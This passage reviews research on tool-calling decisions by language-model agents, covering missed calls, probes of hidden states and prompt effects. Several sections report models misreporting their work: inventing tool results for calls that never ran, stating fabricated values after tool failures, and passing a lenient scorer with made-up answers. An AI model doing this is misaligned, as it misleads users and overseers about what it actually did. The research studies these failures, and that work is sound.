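An agent may also call a tool that doesn't exist. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) counted invented tool names separately from calls that failed during execution. Its 108 tasks involve applications such as email, spreadsheets and online shops, with about 70 tools available in each task. Every model made some calls that failed during execution, but how often this happened was not significantly related to the model's success rate. Li and colleagues suggest that error messages can help a model work out how a tool behaves. The leading models rarely invented tool names, which Li and colleagues think does more harm.

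A wrong argument that the tool accepts produces no error message. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured the effect on seven older models using simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. Each model did the same tasks twice, and in one run software altered one argument of the first call before executing it, for example by changing London to Manchester. The alteration raised the share of wrong final answers from 52% to 75% across all 1,085 pairs of runs, and from 26% to 71% in the pairs where the altered call ran without an error. The models could have noticed that the result was for the wrong city and repeated the call, but they rarely did.

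Some of these simulated tools create events and book appointments. With real tools of that kind, someone also has to notice and cancel any booking that results from an unneeded call or a wrong date.

### Missed calls

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models for missed calls, unneeded calls and whether they used what the tool returned. Of the 1,000 tasks, 750 need a tool, in fields such as finance, medicine and law. The tool returns an invented value that differs from the one a model is likely to remember, so the answer shows which value the model used. The other 250 are questions the model should answer directly, although it has the same tools. The system prompt includes instructions on when to call a tool and when not to.

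The next table shows recall and false-positive rates for eight of the models, calculated from Soni's results. The last column gives the share of tasks needing a tool in which the model called the tool but did not use the result.

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Result ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 88% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 86% | 0% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 0% | 4% |
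| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 83% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81% | 0% | 2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81% | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 78% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 98% | 30% |

Apart from the two Llama models, the models missed 12% to 29% of the calls they needed but made a call on at most 1.6% of the questions that needed none. This rate of unneeded calls is far below the 20% that leading models average on BFCL's irrelevance tests, probably partly because Soni's instructions said when to answer directly. The questions may also be easier to recognise as needing no call. Cheng and colleagues also found a higher rate of missed calls than of unneeded calls in seven of their eight comparisons.

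Under the bell-curve model, Grok-4.3's two rates imply a d of about 3.6, more than double the figures for Llama and Qwen on When2Call's close mismatches. At that d, a threshold halfway between the two groups would give a recall of about 96% and a false-positive rate of about 4%. Real scores may not follow bell curves that far into the tails, but the calculation suggests Grok-4.3 could call tools more readily on these tasks without making many unneeded calls.

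Llama 3.1 70B called a tool slightly more often on questions that needed none than on tasks that needed one, and it missed 24% of the calls it needed to make. Soni's description of the Llama models as always calling is therefore not quite right. However, Soni counts a call only if it was valid and ran, so some of the missed calls may have been malformed attempts.

Another weakness of the missed-call rates is that the tool's values are invented, so a model that answers from memory gets no credit even if its answer is true in the real world. Skipping the lookup is a clear mistake for today's share price but may be harmless for a well-known statute.

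Ignoring a tool's result is a separate error from missing a call, but it may leave the user with the same wrong answer. It was most common in finance. Excluding the two Llama models, the median rate was 12% in finance and less than 1% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and company values may interfere with the use of the figures the tool returns.

In longer tasks, models can also give up too early. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (Hwang, Xuan and Kim, 2026) tested three open models on multi-turn tasks and suggested the correct next tool at every step. The models still scored 0.64 to 0.68 out of 1. Picking the wrong tool caused just 4% of the remaining failures. The most common cause was giving up without making a necessary call.

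Stronger models miss calls too. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety, for Claude Mythos 5. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of the card, Anthropic identified six recurring kinds of failure from 886 sessions of everyday use inside the company. For example, the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

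### Claims about calls that never ran

A model that has not called a tool may still write as if it had. Gurram tested 13 models for this, counting runs in which no tool had returned anything but the answer still reported a tool's result or a completed action. The rate was zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3 8B, an open model based on Llama. These are minimum figures, because Gurram's automatic rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged in the same runs.

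The software was partly responsible for the missing calls. In 469 runs by commercial models, no call ran, but in 462 of these the model had written a call and then a final answer in the same response. The software accepted the final answer and ended the run without executing the call. The model's error in these runs was therefore making up the tool's result, not omitting the call. Software that stopped the model's output after the call would have prevented this. The interface also affected how often calls ran. Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its native call format.

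Made-up results can also pass a test. Among the runs without altered arguments that Gurram could check, Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 94%. A simple scoring method that looked for words from a reference text in the answer marked 63.4% of the model's answers correct. When Gurram checked the calls and values, only 5.6% were correct.

Soni observed something similar in two small models, GLM-4-9B and Mistral 7B. Neither completed any calls on the tasks that needed one, but some of their answers attributed plausible values to a named tool. Mistral may have written calls that the parser failed to recognise.

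According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's test results, earlier Claude models also often wrote both a call and its result when they lacked a tool, as if a command line or database had produced them. Claude Mythos Preview instead replied that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

### Admitting that a tool returned nothing useful

A model that makes the right call may still answer dishonestly if the tool fails. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) required Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool and always gave it an unusable result. Their main analysis covers 688 questions about fictional records, such as a bank account balance. They counted an answer as dishonest if it presented a value that the result did not support or gave a false reason for not answering.

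When the tool reported an error, none of the answers were dishonest, but when it reported success and returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, 45% were. The overall rate of dishonest answers was 14.1%. It fell to 10.2% without the instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned, and to 0.9% when the model first had to state whether the retrieval had succeeded.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied longer tasks involving files, databases and web requests. They introduced faults in 2,100 runs by four models, and 17% of these runs ended with the agent stating a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for Llama 3.1 8B. Among the types of fault, the rate was highest, at 38%, for incomplete data that looked normal. In one run, the agent received only half of a table's rows and reported a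 total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

An explicit error was less effective at preventing fabrication here than in Sethi and colleagues' test. When the system denied the agent permission to read something, 15% of runs still ended in a fabricated answer. This may be because a longer task gives the agent other data to construct an answer from.

Both studies measure how a model responds after a tool fails. They gave the models tools in every condition, so they can't show whether access to a tool, such as web search, makes a model less likely to say that it doesn't know something.

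In Kaynar and colleagues' runs with incomplete or corrupted data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once in 91% of cases. The fault was permanent, so repeating the call would not have helped, but each task had another way to get the answer. The agent had made the first call it needed and then missed the next one. GLM-5.2 made the opposite error at Funnel, where it kept repeating a query that could return only 20 rows. Both agents needed to try something different or report that they could not get the full data.

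## What the model's internal state shows

There are two main explanations for why a model calls tools at the wrong times. One is that its internal state does not distinguish the sums it will get wrong from those it will get right. In that case, the model needs better information about its own abilities. The other is that its internal state does distinguish them, but the difference has little effect on whether it calls a tool. Cheng and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap", and fixing it requires a stronger link between the information the model already has and the token it writes.

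Error counts can't distinguish the two faults, because both produce the same missed and unneeded calls. Researchers have therefore looked at the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes while predicting the next token.

### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a hidden state for every token. A hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B and 8,192 in Llama 3.3 70B. The states at the last token of the prompt matter most here, because the model computes the first token of its response from them.

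A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a hidden state. To build one for tool necessity, researchers run many requests through the model, save the hidden states, and label each request 1 if it needs a tool and 0 if it doesn't. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total to a probability:

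p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for requests labelled 1 and low for the others. The language model itself doesn't change. The weights also define a direction, and moving a hidden state along it raises the probe's estimate that the request needs a tool.

A probe with thousands of weights can usually fit any labels, even random ones, if it has fewer training examples than weights, so only its score on new requests is informative. Researchers can also shuffle the training labels and check that this score falls to chance.

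Researchers use two main scores. AUROC is another name for the AUC described earlier, here calculated from the probe's scores. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) applies to yes-or-no predictions:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "needed" and "not needed" predictions, FP is the number of requests wrongly predicted to need a tool, and FN is the number wrongly predicted not to. A perfect predictor scores 1 and random guessing averages 0. Always predicting the more common label also scores 0, so MCC is more useful than accuracy when few requests need a tool. The invented model in the first section, with 60 correct calls, 30 unneeded calls, 20 missed calls and 90 correct direct answers, has an MCC of 0.49.

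### Probes for tool necessity

Wang and colleagues trained probes on a middle layer of three Qwen2.5 models. The AUC was 0.9994 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 0.9996 for the 1.5-billion model and 0.9989 for the 8-billion model, compared with about 0.50 when the labels were shuffled. Yet the 1.5-billion model called a tool on only 11.5% of the requests that needed one. Wang and colleagues suggest this is partly because the marker that opens a tool call has to outscore every other token early in the response, so a hidden state can favour a call without favouring it enough to produce one.

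Their labels were the same for every model, whereas *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* labelled a task as needing a tool if the particular model failed it without one. For each of six models, the researchers trained a probe on 900 tasks, using the combined hidden states from all layers at the last token of the prompt. On 2,250 new tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.89 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B. For all six models, it was lowest on tasks of medium difficulty, at 0.83 to 0.91. Training on only 90 tasks was enough for an AUROC above 0.81.

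### From need to action

Cheng and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on the same hidden states. One predicts whether the model needs the tool, according to their ten-run rule, and the other predicts whether it will call the tool. They trained a pair at every layer for each of the last 20 tokens of the request, and kept 30% of the data for testing.

On arithmetic, the necessity probes reached an MCC above 0.4 across much of the middle and late layers for most models. For comparison, the next table gives the MCC between need and the models' actual calls, calculated from the published counts, and the MCC between need and the models' answers when Cheng and colleagues asked them whether they needed a tool.

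| Model | Arithmetic, calls | Arithmetic, yes-or-no answers | TruthfulQA, calls | TruthfulQA, yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.23 | undefined (always "no") |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.07 | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.04 |

The best arithmetic probes therefore predict whether a tool is needed much better than the models' behaviour or answers do. The probes did less well on TruthfulQA, where they passed 0.4 mainly near the end of the request in the two Llama models. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because longer arithmetic expressions are harder, so the difficulty is visible in the problem, while the wording of a factual question gives little sign of how hard it is.

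The action probes reached 0.4 over large regions of nearly every model on both subjects. The hidden states therefore contain a good deal of information about the model's coming decision before it has written anything.

Cheng and colleagues then compared the directions of the two probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If a model called tools based only on its need for them, the directions should align. They partly aligned in some middle layers, especially in the Qwen models on arithmetic. But in the late layers, at the last token before the model starts its output, the similarity fell close to zero. In Llama 3.1 70B, it was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA at the final layer.

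To locate the errors, they compared three things for each request: whether the model needed the tool, what the necessity probe predicted at the last token and layer, and whether the model made a call. If the model needed a calculator and the probe predicted this, but the model answered directly, they placed the error between recognition and action. If the probe instead predicted that no calculator was needed, they placed the error in recognition. Errors between recognition and action were far more common for both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on both subjects.

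These errors might have come from borderline requests on which the probe's output was near 0.5. To check, Cheng and colleagues plotted the output against the model's probability of calling, defined as

P(call) = p(trigger token) / (p(trigger token) + p(most probable other token)).

Under greedy decoding, the model makes a call when the probability it assigns to calling is above 0.5. Many errors occurred where the probe's output was close to 0 or 1, so uncertainty about whether a call was needed doesn't seem to be the main cause. However, the plot covers all the requests, including those used to train the probe. Probes often give extreme outputs on their training examples, so those outputs are weak evidence that the model was certain.

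### What the tracing and the angles can show

An accurate probe will almost automatically place most of the model's errors after recognition. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues used the necessity probe's output as the decision for each request outside its training data, so the remaining errors came from the probe. The table compares the probe's error rate with the model's and with the rate for never calling a tool.

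| Model and subject | Model's own decisions | Never calling | Necessity probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 14% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 41% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 26% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 28% | 15.9% |

The probe beats never calling in every row, though by only about 5 points for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic. There, the model is wrong on 41.6% of problems and the probe on 9.4%. Even if all the probe's errors fell on problems the model also got wrong, the probe would still be right on more than three-quarters of the model's errors. The same would be true of any equally accurate predictor, including an external program that counted each problem's digits. The tracing therefore locates the fault only if the probe reads something that works as the model's own estimate of its ability.

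The right angle between the two directions is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because probes with orthogonal directions can make almost identical predictions. This can happen when two numbers in the hidden state nearly always rise and fall together, and one probe puts all its weight on the first number while the other puts all its weight on the second.

The similarity may also be low simply because the probes learned to predict need and action, which barely correlate in these models. But the labels are the same at every layer, so this can't explain why the similarity falls between the middle and late layers. That fall is better evidence that a link between need and action weakens before the model writes its first token.

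### Evidence that models misjudge their abilities

Zeng and colleagues favour the other explanation. They argue that models have a "knowledge epistemic illusion", meaning they underestimate what they can do alone and call tools to make up for it. Their evidence is behavioural and comes from the experiment mentioned in the previous section, in which each model tried every maths problem 1,024 times without tools.

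Making 1,024 attempts at each problem gives a precise estimate of the model's success rate. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, compared with about 9 points with ten attempts. Zeng and colleagues sorted the problems into 11 groups by this rate, ran each problem another eight times with a Python interpreter available, and counted the calls.

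The number of calls stayed roughly level as the success rate without tools rose, though it should have fallen if calls reflected ability. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved without tools more than 90% of the time, which was more than it averaged on problems it usually got wrong. Both Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call on problems they solved without tools less than 20% of the time. Zeng and colleagues attribute these missing calls to the model mistaking an unsolved problem for a solved one.

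The finding about easy problems is better supported, since more than half of the problems were in the group above 90%. There were few hard problems. In a separate sorting based on eight attempts, Qwen3-8B got only 72 of the 1,379 problems wrong more than half the time. It's also unclear how many of those calls would have helped. Access to tools improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy most on problems that it solved 20% to 40% of the time without them, and a Python interpreter may be of little use when a model has no workable approach to a competition problem.

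A larger difficulty is that Zeng and colleagues never measure a model's estimate of its own chance of success. In their theory, a model calls a tool when its estimate of the gain in accuracy exceeds the cost, and it calls too often when it underestimates its chance of succeeding without the tool. They infer the low estimate from the excess calls. But a model would make the same calls if its estimate were accurate but had little effect on its decisions, or if training had made it prone to call tools regardless of the problem.

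One of their own measurements shows that the models' answers contain information about ability. They calculated the entropy of the 1,024 answers to each problem, which is 0 if all answers agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two. Entropy fell as accuracy rose, so the models gave more consistent answers to problems they could solve, even though their tool calls didn't track ability. This alone doesn't show a knowing-doing gap, because a model writing a single response has no access to the other 1,023.

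### Whether a readable signal amounts to knowledge

The title *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* overstates the paper's probe results. The researchers supply the labels, and training searches the thousands of numbers in the model's hidden state for any combination that predicts them. The language model never sees the labels and might not use that combination. The hidden state also contains much information about the request's wording and subject. If that information is enough to predict whether a tool is needed, a probe will succeed whether or not the model represents its own limits.

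This is a particular concern with near-perfect scores. Wang and colleagues built their test from public collections of instructions and questions, using subject-specific filtering rules to pick requests that do and don't need a tool. Such rules can leave the two groups with visibly different wording, and the results for their smallest model are a reason to suspect that this happened. The model never called a tool during the test, even when its hidden states were steered, yet its probe had an AUC of 0.9994. The probe evidently detected some property of the requests that a model can represent without being able to use tools.

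The hard tasks in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* also have obvious features. They include sums with numbers in the trillions, made-up ciphers and questions about invented entities such as "Taskforce Nimbus-73". A person could guess that these need a tool without knowing anything about the model.

On six collections of more ordinary factual questions, new probes for Qwen3-4B had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.84, compared with 0.95 on the main test. Most were trained on 250 examples, but a smaller training set can't explain the drop, since 225 examples were enough to reach 0.93 on the main test. Without retraining, the probe from the main test still had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.80 on the factual questions, so it had learned something more general than the quirks of its training tasks.

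The researchers also trained a difficulty probe to tell easy tasks from hard ones, without labels for whether Qwen3-4B could solve them. They used this probe and the necessity probe separately to steer the model's decisions. At one setting, the model answered 84.8% of tasks correctly with the necessity probe, making 0.46 calls per task, and 82.2% with the difficulty probe, making 0.47. Neither probe was better at every setting. Labels specific to the model therefore helped, but only a little where the numbers of calls were similar. The necessity probe also had more training tasks (900 rather than 600), because the difficulty probe's training left out tasks of medium difficulty. The researchers acknowledge that the necessity probe may still depend on visible signs of difficulty.

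*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a related decision, which tool to call, and includes a stronger check. Wu, Wang and colleagues averaged the hidden states from a few example requests for each tool, then predicted the right tool for a new request by finding the average closest to its hidden state. They compared this method with a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns text into a vector, and gave the encoder only the request. On BFCL, the encoder identified the right tool about as well as the hidden states did. On Huang and colleagues' benchmark, where the tools were similar to one another, the encoder did better than the hidden states of two of the three models.

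The researchers then changed the order of the tools in the prompt, which sometimes changed the model's choice even though the request was the same. A method that used only the request would match the old and new choices equally often. In Gemma 3 4B, predictions from the hidden states matched the choice the model made with the same tool order 172 times and its choice with the other order 75 times, so the hidden states carried information about the model's own decision. The split was 76 to 76 in Qwen 3 4B, and 92 to 80 in Llama 3.1 8B, which was too close to pass the researchers' test.

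A hidden state could also encode what a request requires without encoding whether the model can provide it. For example, it might encode that a problem requires long multiplication but not how many digits the model can handle. *Structured but Silent* (2026) examines whether hidden states encode the capabilities a request requires, and notes that earlier work mostly examined yes-or-no decisions about calling tools or tried to detect failures.

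Cheng and colleagues' labels differ so much between models that they would allow a direct test of this. Researchers could train one probe to predict Qwen3-8B's failures from its own hidden states and another to predict the same failures from Llama's. If the two did equally well, they would probably be detecting how difficult the problems were. If the first did clearly better, Qwen3-8B's hidden states would contain information about its own abilities.

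### Whether the signal affects the decision

A probe finds a correlation, so researchers need to change the hidden state to learn whether the signal has any effect. Wang and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for requests that don't need a tool from the average for requests that do. They added the resulting direction to a middle layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model and measured the change in the trigger token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

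| Change to the hidden state | Change in logit, strength 0.25 | Change in logit, strength 1 | Change in probability, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the direction | +0.21 | +0.84 | +5.5 points |
| Subtract the direction | −0.22 | −0.94 | −5.5 points |
| Add a random direction | −0.004 | −0.05 | −0.2 points |

Raising the trigger token's score by 0.84 multiplies its odds against another token by about 2.3 if the other token's score stays the same. The random direction had the same length but almost no effect, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the result. The direction that separates the two groups of requests therefore influences the decision to call. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that the directions for need and action partly align in some middle layers.

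The direction may represent something other than need, because the difference between the two averages includes everything that distinguishes the groups, such as their subject or wording. If more of the requests that need a tool are sums, adding the direction may make the hidden state resemble that of a sum, and the model may have learned to call a calculator for sums. A direction that separates requests by subject but not by need would be a better comparison than a random one.

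Cheng and colleagues got a larger effect with the direction from their action probe. Adding it where Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had missed a call produced the call in 98% to 100% of cases, except for Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, where it did so in 66%. Subtracting it where the models had made a redundant call stopped the call in 94.5% to 100% of cases. The action direction therefore strongly influences calls, but Cheng and colleagues did not run the same experiment with the necessity direction, and they describe their evidence about recognition as correlational.

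### How far both explanations can hold

The two explanations conflict less than they first appear to, partly because "misjudge" can mean two things. It can mean that a model's calls don't track its ability, which is what Zeng and colleagues show. The probes show that hidden states contain information that predicts ability, at least on some subjects, and both findings can be true of the same model on the same problem. The explanations conflict only if "misjudge" means that the model has no usable information about its chance of success. On arithmetic, the probe results count against this second meaning, since even a crude signal of difficulty would have improved the models' decisions.

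If Cheng and colleagues' probe fairly measures what a model registers about its need for a tool, the probe's error rate limits the share of mistakes that misjudging that need could explain. The limit is 23% for Qwen3-8B and 39% for Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, and 65% and 55% on TruthfulQA. The true shares should be lower, because these figures assume that the model was also wrong wherever the probe was. But if the probe mostly detects how hard a question looks, the models may register less about their own limits than its results suggest, and misjudgement could explain more of the mistakes.

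Misjudgement is a more plausible explanation for missed calls on factual questions than on arithmetic. A model that has learned one of the falsehoods in TruthfulQA may give the same wrong answer every time. Its hidden state may then look much as it does when it answers correctly, which would leave little for a probe to detect or for the model to use in deciding whether to search. In long multiplication, the length of the numbers already indicates that the problem is hard, yet the models often failed to use the calculator.

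## What prompts can and cannot control

The simplest remedy for missed and unneeded calls is to tell the model in the prompt when to use its tools. This requires no training or access to hidden states, and a developer can rewrite a prompt in minutes. Prompts can change how often a model calls tools, but most of the evidence suggests that they have much less effect on which requests lead to a call.

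### Three prompts for one small model

Wang and colleagues compared three prompts on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, whose hidden states separated the two groups of requests almost perfectly. Their benchmark has 1,600 requests about mathematics, code, search and translation, and they set some aside for testing.

The first condition used a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) without examples. The second added a few worked examples, and the third had no system prompt. The call counts in the table are inferred from the published rates, which fit a test set with 96 requests of each kind.

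| Prompt | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct calls (of 96) | Spurious calls (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, no examples | 11.5% | 14.6% | 11 | 14 |
| System prompt with examples | 20.8% | 27.1% | 20 | 26 |
| No system prompt | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The examples nearly doubled both rates, adding nine correct calls and 12 spurious ones. They also reduced the share of calls that followed the required format from 100% to 82%.

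Recall is below the false-positive rate under both system prompts, which gives a d of about −0.15 without examples and −0.20 with them. Gaps this small could easily arise by chance with 96 requests of each kind, so the model is probably not worse than chance at deciding when to call a tool. But the examples made it call tools more often without helping it distinguish requests that need a tool from those that don't.

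The zeros in the last row are less informative. The system prompt presumably explained how to write a call, so without it the model was unlikely to produce the exact marker the parser requires.

A larger model can have the same problem. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in Wang and colleagues' tests called a tool on 30% of the requests that needed one and 28% of those that didn't. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did much better, at 44% and 8%. In a condition the paper labels "prompt-only", the Llama model's rate rose to 50% on requests that needed a tool and stayed at 8% on the others. A prompt can therefore reduce missed calls without adding unneeded ones, though the gain came from about six requests if this test also had 96 of each kind.

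### Five instructions on a larger benchmark

When2Tool, the benchmark in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, allows a more detailed comparison. It has 18 environments, each with its own type of task and tools. Six involve calculation, such as arithmetic, statistics and matrices; six involve knowledge, such as historical dates and the rules of games; and six involve following a procedure, such as tracing a computer program or finding a gap in a calendar. Fifteen environments have single-step tasks. In the other three, the model must find three results in a row, each depending on the one before.

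Every environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. The easy ones include adding 20 to 20 and naming the capital of France. The researchers simulated all the tools, and a program checks each answer against the correct one.

The difficulty labels are only a rough guide to whether a call is redundant. Without tools, the six models solved an average of 69% of easy tasks, 54% of medium ones and 16% of hard ones. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest, solved only 37% of easy tasks, so calling a tool on them was often reasonable.

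Each model received five prompts. The default had no explicit requirement about tools. The other four were instructions to treat tool use as mandatory, to use tools only if necessary, to use them sparingly because they were expensive, and to use no tools.

With the default prompt, the models made between about 2,100 and 4,400 calls on the 2,250 single-step tasks, which the researchers describe as overuse. The description fits Llama 3.3 70B, which made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks although it could solve about three-quarters of them without tools. It fits Qwen3-1.7B less well, since that model made 864 calls on the same tasks.

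The next table shows how three of the instructions changed the results, averaged over the six models.

| Instruction | Calls per easy task | Calls per hard task | Accuracy on easy tasks | Accuracy on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only if necessary | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.3 points | −1.9 points |
| Expensive, use sparingly | −0.55 | −0.35 | −6.3 points | −11.1 points |
| Do not use any tools | −0.72 | −0.69 | −18.1 points | −41.4 points |

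Telling models to call tools "only if necessary" hardly changed how many calls most of them made. Qwen3-32B, for example, made 2,394 calls instead of 2,404. The instruction doesn't specify which tasks need a tool, so a model that already misjudges this will probably continue to do so. Among the exceptions, Qwen3-4B made 13% fewer calls, but its accuracy fell by 3.5 points.

The instruction to use tools sparingly had a much larger effect. The researchers measured the tradeoff by dividing the accuracy lost, in percentage points, by the number of calls saved per task. For Qwen3-4B the result was 17.3 on easy tasks, 24.1 on medium tasks and 42.4 on hard ones, which means the model got about 42 more answers wrong for every 100 calls it saved on hard tasks. Saving those calls would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer were less than about 2.4 times as bad as a call, or less than about 5.8 times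 as bad on easy tasks.

The researchers conclude that prompts reduce calls indiscriminately, which is a little too strong. On average, the models cut more calls from easy tasks than from hard ones, so the instruction was somewhat selective. This difference is better evidence than the accuracy losses, because a call helps more on a task that the model can't do alone, and even removing calls at random would lower accuracy more on hard tasks. The instruction was not selective enough to protect accuracy on the hard tasks, where the models made about one fewer call for every three tasks.

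### The same words on different models

Averages over six models hide how differently the models responded. The next table shows results for four of them under the default prompt and under the instruction to use tools sparingly.

| Model | Calls, default | Calls, "sparingly" | Accuracy, default | Accuracy, "sparingly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2,118 | 484 | 89.2% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,211 | 1,020 | 93.7% | 77.3% |
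| Qwen3-32B | 2,404 | 1,912 | 94.1% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4,377 | 3,431 | 83.1% | 84.2% |

Qwen3-14B made about 1,190 fewer calls and got about 370 more answers wrong. Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, made about 490 fewer calls and got only about 18 more answers wrong. Both Llama models became slightly more accurate, with Llama 3.1 8B gaining 2 points. Llama 3.3 70B had been making almost two calls per task, so many of those calls were probably unnecessary.

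This is the study's best evidence for simple prompting. If a model calls tools far too often, asking it to call them less can save money and do no harm. But a developer who tested the instruction on Llama 3.3 70B and then switched to Qwen3-14B would lose 16 points of accuracy.

The effect of an instruction also depends on the task. On the 450 multi-step tasks, telling Qwen3-4B to use tools sparingly reduced its calls from 1,719 to 83, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.6%. On single-step tasks, the same instruction lowered its accuracy by 18.5 points. Even when the prompt ruled out tools, the model got 75.9% of the multi-step tasks right.

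Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, called tools too rarely on these tasks. It made only 985 calls by default, although each task has three steps, and got 62.4% right. Telling it that tool use was mandatory raised its calls to 1,243 and its accuracy to 77.8%. A simple instruction to call tools can therefore correct a serious case of missed calls, at least where most calls are useful.

Banning tools in the prompt does not guarantee that a model won't call them. Qwen3-32B still made 451 calls on the single-step tasks after the prompt told it not to use any tools. A developer who needs certainty can instead use a software setting such as vLLM's "none".

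All six are open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models of late 2026 are far more capable. The difference between Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B might mean that stronger models follow such instructions more sensibly, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Reasoning before the decision

Many developers ask a model to think before it acts. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* repeated all five prompts with an added instruction telling the model to first reason about whether it could solve the task directly, then act on that assessment.

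The reasoning step helped some models choose better when to call tools. When the prompt told Qwen3-14B to use tools sparingly, it made 1,020 calls without the reasoning step and 1,034 with it, but its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 85.5%. Since the number of calls barely changed, the gain came from better decisions about when to call or from the reasoning itself, which may have helped the model solve more tasks without tools. The accuracy lost per saved call fell from 14.9 to 6.6 points on easy tasks but remained high on hard tasks, at 34.7 points.

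With the default prompt, reasoning reduced Qwen3-14B's calls by 28%, to 1,589, and its accuracy by 1.7 points. Many developers would accept that trade-off, although the extra reasoning takes time and tokens. Reasoning halved the smaller Qwen3-4B's calls but lowered its accuracy more, from 89.2% to 83.4%.

The largest gain was Qwen3-1.7B's on the multi-step tasks. With the default prompt, its accuracy rose from 21% to 56%, while its tool calls fell from 1,180 to 345. The researchers suggest that explicit reasoning helps small models plan a chain of steps. The model may also have been poor at using what the tools returned, since telling it to use tools sparingly, without the reasoning step, raised its accuracy to 41%.

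On the single-step tasks, the reasoning step lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 83.1% to 47.9%. Both models wrote that they would call a tool but never produced a call that the software could recognise. Llama 3.3 70B made no calls even when the prompt required tool use.

The models apparently chose to use a tool but wrote this in ordinary language, which executes nothing, so these are missed calls but not errors of judgement. These missed calls also distort the reasoning step's averages across all six models, making the step look worse than it was for the Qwen models. A developer who tries this kind of prompt should therefore first check that calls still run.

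### Asking the model what it needs

Another approach is to ask the model whether it needs help and use its answer to decide whether to call a tool. Wu and colleagues tried three wordings, none of which mentioned a particular tool. One asked the model to fill in a form stating whether it needed a tool, another asked "Do you need help to answer the question?", and the third asked whether it knew the answer.

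The models often gave inconsistent replies to the three wordings, whereas a person who knew their own limits would answer all three consistently. Wu and colleagues describe the models' stated need as highly sensitive to the format of the prompt, and none of the wordings made it match the cases where searching actually helped. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that asking their models a preliminary question about need changed whether they went on to call a tool.

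The link between what a model reports and what it does also varies from model to model. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had reported needing help, but GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting that it didn't need help. So a prompt that improves a model's self-assessment may not improve its tool calls.

A developer can also state the cost of each call and leave the model to economise. In their budget tests, Wu and colleagues told the models the price of a search, the total budget, and how many questions they had answered and searches they had made so far. One version of the prompt also stated how many searches remained, while the other left the models to work this out.

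Most models searched less as the price rose, but they regularly exceeded the budget even when the prompt stated the number of searches left. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest to staying within it. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-30B-Instruct often overspent even at prices above $50, when the budget covered fewer than 200 searches. When the models had to work out for themselves how many searches were left, none controlled its spending.

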